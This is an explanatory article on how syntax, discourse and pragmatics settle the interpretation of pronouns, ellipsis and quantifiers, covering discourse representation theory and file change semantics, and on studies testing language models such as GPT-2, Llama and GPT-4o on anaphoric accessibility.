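# Anaphora, ellipsis and quantifiers in language models: interpretation that syntax alone does not settle

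## What grammar settles and what it leaves to context

Grammar narrows the interpretation of anaphora, ellipsis and quantifiers but does not settle it. Anaphora is the use of an expression, such as a pronoun, whose interpretation depends on another expression in the text, called its antecedent. In "John left. He said he was ill", the antecedent of "he" is "John". Ellipsis is the omission of words whose content the reader recovers from context, as when "Claudia did too" follows "Mary Anne took out the garbage". A quantifier is an expression of amount, such as "every", "a", "few" or "some", and its scope is the part of the sentence's meaning it applies to. People usually interpret all three without noticing, using information that the sentence does not contain. Linguists and computer scientists now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same kinds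 of sentence to find out how much of that information training on text can supply.

The definition of anaphora is rough, though the central cases are not in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* entry, the definition is too broad, since the interpretation of "bank" in "the bank of the river" depends on "river", yet nobody would call "bank" anaphoric. Restricting the term to expressions that take their referent from another expression would make it too narrow, because that would exclude "he" in "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", where "he" refers to no particular lawyer.

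### Three sentences

In "Ann saw herself", the person Ann saw is Ann, while in "Ann saw her" it is someone else. Binding theory, a part of syntax, explains this contrast. In a simplified version, a reflexive such as "herself" must have its antecedent nearby, usually in its own clause, and a plain pronoun must not. So in "Ann thinks Beth saw herself", Beth saw Beth, but in "Ann thinks Beth saw her", the rules exclude Beth and allow either Ann or a third woman. A further rule prevents "she" from referring to Ann in "She said Ann was tired". "She" can refer to Ann in "When she felt tired, Ann lay down", so word order alone does not determine whether the two can be the same person. "Nearby" is also not quite the same as "in the same clause", because "Ann likes the picture of her" can be about a picture of Ann.

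Grammar also requires a pronoun to agree with its antecedent in number, person and gender. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn against applying this too strictly, because English speakers refer to a company as "they" and have used "they" for single individuals for centuries. Agreement and binding together restrict "her" in "Ann saw her" to someone other than Ann whom a speaker would call "she", but they do not determine which person it is. If the previous sentence mentioned Beth and Carol, "her" could grammatically refer to either.

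"Bill likes his boss, and John does too" has fewer readings to choose from. "Does" stands in for a verb phrase, and the first clause supplies "likes his boss", so syntax rules out readings in which John only tolerates a boss or likes a colleague. Syntax does not determine whose boss John likes. If "his" in the first clause means Bill's, John may like Bill's boss (the strict reading) or John's own (the sloppy reading). If "his" means Ed's, because the speaker has just mentioned Ed, then Bill and John both like Ed's boss. Speakers generally reject a reading in which Bill likes Bill's boss and John likes Ed's, though linguists disagree over whether syntax or meaning explains this.

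In "Every farmer owns a donkey", syntax settles that the farmers are the owners and the donkeys are what they own, but it leaves open whether the choice of donkey depends on the choice of farmer. On the surface-scope reading, in which the quantifiers apply in their spoken order, each farmer owns at least one donkey, possibly a different one for each farmer. On the inverse-scope reading, there is one donkey that every farmer owns. In a village where three farmers own just one donkey each and no two share, the sentence is true on the surface reading and false on the inverse one. If all three share one donkey, it is true on both.

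### Where the rest of the interpretation comes from

The remaining choices belong to pragmatics, the part of interpretation that depends on context, shared knowledge and what the speaker is likely to intend. Pragmatics covers hints and irony, which go beyond what a speaker literally says. It also covers facts that help to determine what the speaker said in the first place, such as which meaning of an ambiguous phrase is intended or what an anaphor refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject calls this "near-side" pragmatics. For example, a listener has to work out who "her" refers to before they have a complete statement to believe or doubt.

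Some of the necessary information lies in the discourse, which is a connected stretch of sentences or turns together with the reader's record of what has been said so far. Jurafsky and Martin describe that record as a mental model that the reader builds step by step, with an entry for each person or thing mentioned and for the relations among them. Not every noun phrase creates an entry that a later pronoun can refer to. *Anaphora and Discourse Structure*, by Webber, Joshi and colleagues, borrows a short example about a woman named Sue, who drives an Alfa Romeo too fast. It continues, "Mary races her on weekends. She often beats her." In the last sentence, grammar prevents "she" and "her" from referring to the same woman, but allows either woman to be the winner. Webber and colleagues mark Mary as the winner. The record gives some support for that reading, since Mary was the subject of the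 previous sentence, but a reader who saw only the last sentence would have no basis for choosing.

World knowledge is information that the reader had before the text began. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the best-known example: "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to be the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to be the demonstrators, although the two versions have the same structure and both noun phrases agree with "they". Readers make this switch because they know something about what councils and demonstrators tend to want. Such knowledge also affects how they interpret quantifiers. "Every farmer owns a donkey" suggests many donkeys, because farmers seldom all share one, while "Every farmer obeys a king" suggests one king.

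Two speakers can use the same words, with the same facts in view, for different purposes, so the speaker's intention is a separate matter. Suppose someone asks whether John gets on with his own boss and is told, "Bill likes his boss, and John does too". The listener will probably choose the sloppy reading, because the strict one would not answer the question. Listeners also assume that the speaker has a purpose when they connect whole sentences. In an example from Webber and colleagues, a speaker says "You shouldn't trust John" and adds that John never returns what he borrows. The listener takes the second remark as an explanation of the first, even without a word such as "because", on the assumption that the speaker had a reason for putting them side by side. When listeners can't infer what the speaker means, they ask. For example, "Which one?" is the natural reply to "Can you hand me the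 box?" in a room with two boxes.

These sources of information usually work together. Jurafsky and Martin note that to interpret the council sentence, a reader must see that the second clause explains the first and must also know about councils. A correct answer about such a sentence therefore does not show which information produced it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one source of information and keep the others constant.

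### What a language model is

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model assigns probabilities to the word that follows "So long and thanks for": 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It answers a question the same way, by continuing the text that contains the question.

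Large language models are neural networks whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program goes through an enormous collection of text word by word. At each point it adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The procedure rewards anything that improves prediction. Agreement helps to predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Knowing that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers helps to predict the next word when a text lists them and continues "I was surrounded by", and arithmetic helps to predict the number in a sentence that gives the square root of 4.

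Next-word training does not label the antecedent of a pronoun or the intended reading of an ellipsis. It rewards a correct interpretation only where that interpretation makes some later word more predictable. For example, a novel might say that Bill likes his boss and John does too. John could like Bill's boss or his own, and the text gives a model evidence of which only if it returns to the subject, perhaps by having John send flowers to Bill's boss on the next page. Ordinary writing contains a great deal of such indirect evidence, but it is unevenly spread.

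After initial training on next-word prediction, chatbots learn from examples of instructions with suitable responses, from pairs of responses in which people or other models have preferred one, and from problems with checkable answers.

### Two ways of testing a model

One way to test a model is to read off its probabilities. Researchers usually convert them to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, use the standard definition, which with logarithms to base 2 is:

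surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the word at position i, and the words after the vertical bar are its context. Surprisal is measured in bits. In the example above, "all" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits, while the less likely "that" has 3.64. In the textbook's illustration, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", which is a surprisal of 0.38 bits. Surprisals add up along a text, so the continuation "all the" has a surprisal of about 1.56 bits. Multiplying the probabilities (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34) and taking the negative logarithm gives the same figure.

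Low surprisal does not mean that a sentence is grammatical. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) show that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ (49 bits of surprisal) and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵ (55 bits). The second string is more surprising because its words are rarer. Length and plausibility also affect surprisal, so simply comparing two sentences does not separate these effects from grammaticality.

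The remedy is the minimal pair: two texts that differ in one controlled respect, so that a difference in response can be traced to it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher compares "are" with "is". The context is identical, and if "are" has the lower surprisal across many such items, with the frequency of the verbs balanced, agreement is the likely reason. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give this practice a formal basis. They write the probability of a string s as

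P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where m is a message that someone might want to convey, g records whether the speaker realised it grammatically or made an error, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A string can be probable because it is well formed or because people often want to say that sort of thing. If two strings convey nearly the same message, P(m) is nearly the same for both, and what remains is mostly the effect of grammar. A careless pair loses this advantage. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a message about some man is far more common than one about a Cordelia, and a model could favour the wrong string without any fault in its grammar.

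Sentence pairs can also test knowledge of the world. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare two well-formed sentences, "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Interpretation is harder to test because models assign probabilities to words, not to readings, so the experimenter has to find words that suit one reading better than the other. After "Every farmer owns a donkey", the continuation "The donkey is old" favours a single shared animal and "The donkeys are old" favours several. One continuation may be more common whatever the reading, so a careful design also measures both after an unambiguous control sentence and checks whether the difference between them changes. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of comparison for pronouns.

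The other way is metalinguistic prompting, which means asking a model in words about a sentence's meaning or acceptability, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" or "Whose boss does John like?" It is easy to do and gives an answer that anyone can read. But Hu and Levy point out that such a prompt tests both whether the model has the relevant generalisation and whether it can report the result of applying it. Hu and colleagues suggest imagining a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Such a model could have a complete command of sentence structure and still fail to answer a question about grammaticality. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a later reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) raise the possibility that a model uses an entirely different system for explicit questions about language than for ordinary text.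 Even a right answer is weaker evidence when the example is well known, like the one about the council and the demonstrators, because such examples appear in print with their solutions.

Researchers often cannot choose freely between measuring surprisal and asking a model questions. Companies that sell access to closed models may withhold the probabilities needed to calculate surprisal, so Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their 2023 study, and Zhu and colleagues left out GPT-4o in 2025. Studies of surprisal therefore tend to use smaller or openly available models, while evidence about the strongest models comes mostly from asking them questions.

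### The argument about models

One line of reasoning predicts that models should do badly on sentences like these. It has four steps:

1. Syntax underdetermines the interpretation of pronouns, ellipses and quantifiers.
2. People settle the interpretation with knowledge of the discourse and with pragmatic reasoning.
3. Training on text gives models that knowledge incompletely or unreliably.
4. So models should do worse on such interpretation than on grammar.

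Steps 1 and 2 are about language, and whether they are true does not depend on language models. Steps 3 and 4 are empirical claims about models, so they can be true of one model and false of its successor.

The three sentences about Ann, Bill and the farmers are good evidence for step 1, provided that "syntax" means the structure of single sentences. Some philosophers and linguists think that the rules of language extend beyond single sentences. Stojnić, Stone and Lepore (2017), in *Discourse and logical form*, argue that the linguistic meaning of a pronoun fully determines its value in a context, much as the meaning of "I" does, so hearers don't have to guess whom the speaker intends by "he". This mainly affects step 2. If linguistic conventions settle what others leave to general reasoning, then a model needs to learn a richer set of conventions, but text is full of examples of them in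 use, and step 3 becomes somewhat less appealing.

Opinion divides most sharply over step 3. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes the sceptics Bender and Hanna, for whom models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If that is right, a model would seem badly placed to work out what a speaker intends. Lupyan disagrees and holds that models have learned to use language. Futrell and Mahowald dispute the inference behind such scepticism. They argue that a system that learns from strings of words need not be limited to representing strings, just as people learn language from sound but can represent more than sound. This is a good reply to anyone who holds that text could never supply the knowledge in question, though, as Futrell and Mahowald accept, how much of it a given model has acquired still has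 to be measured.

Step 4 needs more than step 3 because it also assumes that models learn grammar better than they learn the rest. This is plausible, and Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a model may master linguistic form but not what utterances imply. Step 4 also needs a human baseline. People disagree about some of these sentences, so a model that divides its probability between the two readings of "Every farmer owns a donkey" may be doing what people do. A fair test of step 4 compares how far models differ from people on interpretation with how far they differ on grammar, using methods that put neither at a disadvantage.

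## Which nouns a later pronoun can refer back to

A story can begin "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest." If the first sentence is instead "Every farmer worked in the field", most English speakers find the second sentence odd, unless "he" refers to a man mentioned earlier in the text. Both versions are grammatical, and "he" agrees with "farmer" in both, but the version with "every" is infelicitous, meaning unacceptable in its context. Linguists mark such sentences with "#".

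To explain the difference, linguists use the term "discourse referent" for an entity that a text introduces and later expressions can refer back to. A discourse referent is accessible at a given point in the text if a pronoun there can refer to it. "A farmer" introduces a referent that stays accessible for the rest of the story. The referent introduced by "every farmer" is accessible only inside its own sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest", where "he" stands for each farmer in turn. When several referents are accessible, the reader still has to choose among them.

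A discourse referent is an entry in the reader's record of the text, so it doesn't have to match anything in the world. A story can introduce an imaginary wolf and keep referring to it. *Pronouns as Definites* (Roberts 2005) describes anaphoric expressions as referring back to these entries rather than to earlier phrases.

### Why ordinary binding fails

Two older accounts of pronouns work well for simple cases. In the first, a pronoun refers to whatever an earlier noun refers to, so "his" can refer to Pedro in "Pedro beats his donkey". The second handles "No farmer beats his donkey", where there is nobody for "his" to refer to. Logicians treat this "his" as a variable that the quantifier "no farmer" binds, so that the sentence is about each farmer and that farmer's own donkey. Binding depends on sentence structure, because the pronoun has to be, roughly, inside the phrase that the quantifier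 combines with. This is why "his" can't mean each farmer's in "His donkey likes no farmer".

Neither account explains the "it" in "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey." If "a donkey" referred to a particular animal, "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" should mean that there is some donkey he doesn't own, but it normally means that he owns none. If "a donkey" is a quantifier, its scope should end with its sentence, so it can't bind "it" in the next one. Letting quantifiers bind pronouns in later sentences would give the wrong meaning in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anaphora gives the example "Few professors came to the party. They had a good time." If "few professors" bound "they", the two sentences together would mean that few professors both came and had a good time. That could be true if many professors came and most were bored, but the actual sentences entail that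 few came.

The same difficulty arises within single sentences. Medieval philosophers already discussed examples such as "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", and Peter Geach brought them back into philosophy in 1962. Linguists call them donkey sentences. A word-for-word translation into predicate logic, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", gives:

∀x[(farmer(x) ∧ ∃y(donkey(y) ∧ own(x, y))) → beat(x, y)]

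The scope of ∃y closes before the arrow, so the last y is not bound and the formula does not say what each farmer beats. Moving ∃y to the front of the formula, just after ∀x, brings the last y into its scope, but the result is far too easy to satisfy:

∀x∃y[(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ own(x, y)) → beat(x, y)]

This only requires that, for each farmer, there be some object of which the conditional is true. Any turnip will do, since a turnip is not a donkey that the farmer owns and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. The formula that matches the usual understanding of the sentence is:

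∀x∀y[(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ own(x, y)) → beat(x, y)]

Predicate logic can therefore express the meaning, but only if "a donkey" is interpreted outside its relative clause and as "every donkey". The phrase undergoes neither change in "Pedro owns a donkey". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) entry points out that a rule allowing these changes in general would make many false predictions.

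### Kamp's discourse representation theory

Hans Kamp (1981) and Irene Heim (1982) independently proposed that "a donkey" introduces a discourse referent and adds the information that this referent is a donkey. On their account, the phrase is neither a name nor a quantifier. Whether it amounts to "some donkey" or "every donkey" depends on where in the discourse it introduces the referent.

In Kamp's discourse representation theory, a hearer builds up a representation as the text goes on. It has a list of discourse referents and a list of conditions on them, and textbooks usually draw it as a box. On one line, the box for "A farmer chased a donkey" is:

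[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

The next sentence, "He caught it", adds the box [v, w: caught(v, w)], where v and w come from the pronouns and still need antecedents. The hearer merges the two boxes, looks for accessible referents and sets v = x and w = y. The merged box is true if some farmer chased and caught some donkey. "A" seems to mean "there is" here only because a box is true when at least one choice of individuals fits it.

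For "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", the construction goes as follows:

1. "Every" creates a pair of boxes inside the main one, with the condition that whatever fits the left box must also fit the right one. "Farmer" puts x in the left box: [ : [x: farmer(x)] (∀x) [ : … ] ].
2. "Who owns a donkey" adds a referent and two conditions on the left: [x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), owns(x, y)].
3. "Beats it" fills the right box with [w: beats(x, w)], where w still needs an antecedent.
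4. The left box is accessible to the right one, so w can be y. The finished representation is [ : [x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), owns(x, y)] (∀x) [ : beats(x, y)] ].

Suppose Pedro owns Dapple and Rosa, and Juan owns Bella. Three pairs fit the left box: Pedro with Dapple, Pedro with Rosa, and Juan with Bella. The sentence is true if the owner beats the donkey in all three pairs. "A donkey" is therefore interpreted like "every donkey", because the condition that "every" sets up applies to all the pairs. The meaning of "a donkey" itself has not changed.

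This is the strong reading. On the weak reading, each owner has to beat only one of his donkeys, so the sentence can be true even if Pedro spared Rosa. The encyclopedia entry notes that the weak reading is the natural one for "Every farmer who owns a tractor uses it to drive to church on Sundays", since nobody takes two tractors to church. In sentences with "most", the quantifier has to count owners, not pairs of an owner and a donkey. Suppose one woman owns ten donkeys and beats them all, while nine other women own one each and don't beat them. If "most" counted pairs, "Most women who own a donkey beat it" would be true, because ten of the nineteen pairs involve a beating, but people judge it false.

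The boxes also make accessibility exact. Every box is accessible to itself, and the relation carries over from one step to the next, so that if A is accessible to B and B to C, A is accessible to C. The remaining rules concern a box K that contains other boxes:

- If K contains "not K′", K is accessible to K′.
- If K contains "K′ or K″", K is accessible to both, but neither of them is accessible to the other.
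- If K contains "if K′, K″" or "every K′, K″", K is accessible to K′ and K′ is accessible to K″.

A pronoun can refer back only to a referent in a box that is accessible from its own. "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" is represented as [x: Pedro(x), ¬[y: donkey(y), owns(x, y)]]. If the next sentence is "It is grey", the pronoun is in the outer box and cannot refer to y, which is in the inner box. The pronoun does have access to x, but "it" is not normally used for a person. "It is grey" is also infelicitous after the donkey sentence because the donkey's referent is inaccessible from outside that sentence, although "it" can refer to the donkey within it.

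### Heim's file change semantics

Heim compared the hearer's record to a file of cards. An indefinite phrase such as "a farmer" starts a new card, and a pronoun adds information to an old one. On this view, the meaning of a sentence is a change to the file. Semanticists call theories of this kind dynamic semantics. Van Eijck and Visser (2010), in *Dynamic Semantics*, give the slogan "meaning is context change potential".

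The lecture slides *PLA, compositional dynamics* (2018) set out a version of Heim's rules. The context s is a set of assignments, each of which records one possibility for who or what is on each card:

- New card i: s[∃i] = {g ∪ (i, x) | g ∈ s, x ∈ D}, where D is the set of all individuals. Each assignment g splits into several, one for each individual that card i might stand for.
- Description: an ordinary predicate such as "farmer" or "worked" removes the assignments that do not fit it.
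- And: s[φ ∧ ψ] = s[φ][ψ]. The hearer processes φ first and then ψ in the changed context.
- Not: s[¬φ] = {g ∈ s | {g}[φ] = ∅}. An assignment survives if trying out φ on it leaves nothing.

Suppose a village has three people. Al and Bo are farmers who both worked, Cass is a teacher, and only Bo dreamed of the harvest. "A farmer" starts card 1, which could at first stand for any of the three, and the word "farmer" then rules out Cass. "Worked" rules out neither farmer. "He dreamed" adds to card 1 and rules out Al. Card 1 now stands for Bo, and later sentences can continue to call him "he".

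The rule for "not" is different. It applies the negated sentence temporarily, checks whether anything is left, and then returns the original assignments, discarding any card started during the test. In this system "every farmer worked" amounts to "no farmer failed to work", which contains a negation, so the farmer's card is discarded too, and a following "He dreamed" has no card to add to.

### Where people accept what the rule excludes

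The rule has exceptions even for single negation. "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote" is acceptable if the speaker has a particular mistake in mind. "A mistake" then takes scope outside the negation, so its referent belongs to the main box.

Double negation is more troublesome. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" is a roundabout way of saying that he owned one, so in principle "It was just away on the meadow" can follow. But the basic forms of Kamp's and Heim's theories both wrongly make the cow inaccessible to the pronoun. In Kamp's theory the cow is inside two negations, and in Heim's the second negation discards the cow's card just as the first did.

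The same happens in "Either there is no bathroom, or it is in a funny place". The noun "bathroom" is under a negation and separated from "it" by "or", yet the sentence is acceptable. Removing the negation makes it unacceptable: "#Either there is a bathroom, or it is in a funny place." A hearer interprets the second half by supposing that the first is false, which means that there is a bathroom for "it" to refer to. A theory in which two negations cancel out and make the referent available again would therefore account for both the cow and the bathroom. If "and" replaces "or", the hearer takes the first half as true, and the sentence contradicts itself: "#There is no bathroom, and it is in a funny place."

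In other cases, the pronoun can refer back to the noun only if the second sentence is read in a particular way. Craige Roberts described a group of these cases in *Modal subordination and pronominal anaphora in discourse* (1989). Her later survey, *Modal Subordination* (2015), begins with Gretel telling Hansel, "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" Gretel need not have a particular wolf in mind, but she must if she continues with "I saw it prowling around outside earlier". The difference is that "would" lets the hearer understand the second sentence as "if a wolf came in, it would eat you first", and the wolf is accessible within that conditional.

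Negation allows the same thing. "John doesn't have a car. It's in the garage" is infelicitous, but "John doesn't have a car. It would be in the garage" is fine, because the hearer supplies "if he had one". Words such as "always" work similarly for habits. After "Usually Fred buys a muffin every morning and eats it at the office", one can say "It's always oat bran" but not "It's being baked". No modal word is required. When Hansel asks what happens if a wolf gets in and Gretel replies that they're in trouble, she means that they will be in trouble if one gets in, not that they already are.

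Telescoping seems to violate the rule for "every" more clearly. In "Each graduate walked up to the stage. She shook the dean's hand and went back to her seat", "she" stands for each graduate in turn, although the first sentence has ended. The second sentence continues a routine that every graduate went through, and readers seem to apply "each graduate" to it too. "Every farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" is harder to read this way, perhaps because working and dreaming do not form a familiar routine.

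### Meaning or pragmatics?

Supporters of discourse representation theory regard accessibility as part of meaning because the rule follows from the definitions of truth for "not", "if" and "every". Changing the rule would therefore change what those words contribute to truth. On this view, form determines which referents are available, and pragmatics only helps to choose among them.

The philosopher Karen S. Lewis argues for a larger role for pragmatics. She treats pronouns as standing for definite descriptions and uses general principles of conversation to explain how the context changes. In "Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey", "it" would then mean "the donkey he owns", but the speaker has just said that there isn't one. Double negation and the bathroom example are also easy to explain without a special rule for cancelling negations, since in both cases there is something that fits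 the description.

Two examples are difficult for an account on which information alone determines what a pronoun can refer to. First, "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" remains acceptable when several farmers worked there, although "the farmer who worked in the field" then fits more than one man. The linguist Barbara Partee noticed the second. If someone drops ten marbles and says "I found all but one of them", they can add "It's probably under the sofa". If they say "I found nine of them", the addition sounds wrong, although both statements give the same information about the missing marble, because only the first mentions that marble.

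Partee's marbles are good evidence that form affects which nouns a pronoun can refer back to, but the wolf and the graduates are equally good evidence that other factors do too. In Roberts's account of modal subordination, words such as "would" restrict which hypothetical situations a sentence can be about, and hearers use pragmatic reasoning to find the intended one. Most plausibly, form sets strong defaults, which hearers override when they can find a suitable supposition or routine. This also fits the experiments below, in which people follow the theoretical rules to very different degrees.

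A language model should therefore be able to learn the defaults from text that conforms to them, but if the sceptics about pragmatics are right, the overrides should be harder to learn.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama, 2022 to 2024

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 then available. They compared the probability of the continuation "and it was the best thing at the picnic" after contexts such as "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael didn't bake a cake". To allow for general differences between the contexts, they also measured the probability of a control continuation, "and it's not a big deal", in which "it" does not refer to a cake. The score was the cake continuation's share of the two continuations' combined probability.

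With one noun in the context, the models matched the theory's predictions on almost all items for negation, "wants to" and "failed to", but they were at chance on items contrasting "I know that" with "I doubt that". People also departed from the theory on these items. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt, which is modal subordination without the word "would".

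A model could pass this test by learning that negative sentences are often followed by an "it" that refers to nothing in particular. Schuster and Linzen therefore put two nouns into each context, as in "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat", and compared "The shirt is blue" with "The hat is blue" as continuations. People were almost always right. The models did worse, especially when an item counted as correct only if the model was right in all four arrangements of the nouns and the negation. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the same continuation in all four arrangements 52.3% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. The researchers also had the two largest models write their own continuations. About 22% of the referring expressions from the largest GPT-2, and 21% of those from GPT-3, referred to something that the context had not introduced, such as a bag that somebody had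 failed to knit.

Schuster and Linzen thought it unlikely that more training data alone would produce human-like behaviour. Two years later, Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, found that newer models had few problems with simple negation. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3 (Meta models with publicly available parameters), as well as OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. Each context mentioned a dog twice, as in "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog", and continued with "The dog is very cute" or "The dogs are very cute". In all or nearly all cases, every model gave "The dog" a higher probability when exactly one man owned a dog than when neither did.

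Language models had trouble when two men each owned a dog. After "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", a reader can't tell which dog "The dog is very cute" refers to, so this sentence should be less probable there than after a context with one dog. When the one dog was John's, in the first clause, people's average ratings followed this pattern for 75% of items, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the only model above chance. Larger versions of Llama 2 did worse than smaller ones in this comparison, so size did not reliably help. Distance explained part of the effect, since models gave "the dog" a higher probability, and people rated it higher, when its owner was in the nearer clause.

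Zhu and Frank's explanation is that the models did not treat the second "a dog" as introducing a new referent, which Heim's theory requires of every indefinite. Changing the second clause to "Mark owns a different dog" did improve the scores. The explanation depends partly on the models having learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, which Zhu and Frank infer from the models' preference for "the dog" over "the dogs" after contexts with one dog. But that preference doesn't show that the models would avoid "the dog" after contexts with two, so they may also have accepted the singular where it doesn't fit.

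### Zhu and colleagues' test of accessibility

Both studies used simple contexts and left out "every", "or" and conditionals, which Zhu and colleagues (2025) included. They built 9,816 sentences from templates, with 32 sets of content words for each experiment, and measured the probabilities that six models assigned: babbage-002, davinci-002, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. They also asked 104 people to choose the more acceptable of two texts, and kept the 85 who got at least 90% of the control items right.

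For "a" against "every", comparing "He dreamed of the harvest" after the two contexts would not be enough, because a model might find sentences with "every farmer" improbable for other reasons. The researchers therefore used a difference of differences. They also measured one-sentence versions with "before he dreamed of the harvest", in which "he" is acceptable after both "a" and "every". Splitting the text into two sentences should then do more damage after "every". A short version of the study, by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Understand Anaphoric Accessibility?*, describes the measure in terms of surprisal, and invented numbers show how it works:

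| | One sentence | Two sentences | Cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A farmer" | 40 bits | 42 bits | 2 bits |
| "Every farmer" | 41 bits | 46 bits | 5 bits |

Splitting the sentence in two adds 3 more bits of surprisal with "every" than with "a", so the model passes this item. If the one-sentence version with "every" had 45 bits instead of 41, the two-sentence version would still have 4 bits more than the one with "a". But splitting would then add only 1 bit with "every", compared with 2 bits with "a", and the model would fail the item. Such a model assigns "every farmer" a low probability in general, and its probabilities show no sensitivity to accessibility.

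The table below shows the percentage of comparisons that matched the theory's prediction, with 50% as chance. The range covers the six models. The last column is for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers could test only by asking it which of two texts was more acceptable.

| Predicted to be better, and worse | People | Six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A farmer", "every farmer" | 94 | 66–86 | 86 |
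| Plain statement, "if" | 80 | 95–100 | 57 |
| Plain statement, "whenever" | 65 | 92–100 | 23 |
| Plain statement, negation | 82 | 64–76 | 76 |
| Double negation, negation | 59 | 39–78 | 78 |
| Plain statement, negation, with "in fact" | 73 | 14–33 | 77 |
| Double negation, negation, with "in fact" | 63 | 48–92 | 81 |
| "Either no … or", "no … and" | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| "Either no … or", "either a … or" | 84 | 98–100 | 84 |
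| "No … or", "no … and" | 91 | 48–76 | 88 |
| "No … or", "either a … or" | 53 | 8–58 | 24 |

In the comparison of "a" with "every", people scored close to the maximum and all six models scored above chance. The paper's text puts the Llama models at around 75%, but its full results give 75% to 86% for them and about two thirds for the two older OpenAI models. The models did worse than people, though the better ones were not far behind.

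For conditionals, by contrast, the six models followed the theory more closely than people did. The theory excludes "It is a big one" after "If the farmer owns a cow, he beats it". The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because people judged a pair of texts and the models' scores came from four. Still, people's score of 65% for "whenever" suggests that they could often make sense of the excluded version.

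This was clearer when the continuation was "He also feeds it". People preferred it after the conditional, contrary to the theory, while the six models still preferred it after a plain statement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people were telescoping, meaning that they read the new sentence as still under the "if", so that the farmer feeds any cow he owns. "He" may encourage this reading because it refers back to the subject of the previous sentence. The models followed the textbook rule more closely than people did, as one would expect if they had learned the rule but not when telescoping overrides it.

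The models differed on double negation. The two 8-billion-parameter models preferred the cow continuation after a single negation to the same continuation after a double one, with scores of 40% and 39%. But the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 78% and the two older OpenAI models about 75%, all well above the human score of 59%. Scoring above people is not necessarily better if the aim is to resemble them. The printed sample items also have a small flaw, because the continuation after the double negation, "It was just away on the meadow", includes the word "just" and the one after the single negation does not. This adds a word to the total surprisal for the double negation.

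The researchers then put "in fact" before the continuation, which should not affect accessibility. This raised every model's score for double negation and pushed every model below chance on the easier comparison between a plain statement and a negation. The direction of people's preferences did not change. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on particular words where people used structure. They may be right, but the measure adds up the surprisal of the whole continuation, including "in fact". Writers use "in fact" far more often after a denial than after a plain statement such as "The farmer owned a cow". A model could therefore fall below chance because "in fact" is more probable after the negation, even if the model's treatment of "it" had not changed. Measuring only the words after "in fact" would separate the two explanations better, though not completely.

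For "or", the researchers compared whole sentences that differ in length and vocabulary, so they corrected for both with a score called the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − Σ log p(w)) / |s|

Here p(s) is the probability the model gives to sentence s, p(w) is the general frequency of each word w in it, and |s| is the number of tokens. With "either", the models were almost perfect on sentences like the one about the bathroom. Without it, "There was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" got much lower scores, and most models preferred the infelicitous "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian". According to the theory, "either" should make no difference, but removing it from the good sentence also lowered people's score against the same infelicitous sentence, from 84% to 53%. This comparison therefore doesn't support a sharp contrast between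 models that follow words and people who follow structure.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that theories of accessibility describe what speakers know about their language, while experiments also pick up plausibility, word frequency and the effort of reading an awkward sentence. They found that the models' preferences tended to be stronger for items that people agreed on. This suggests that the models had learned some of the variation in human judgements as well as the accessibility rule.

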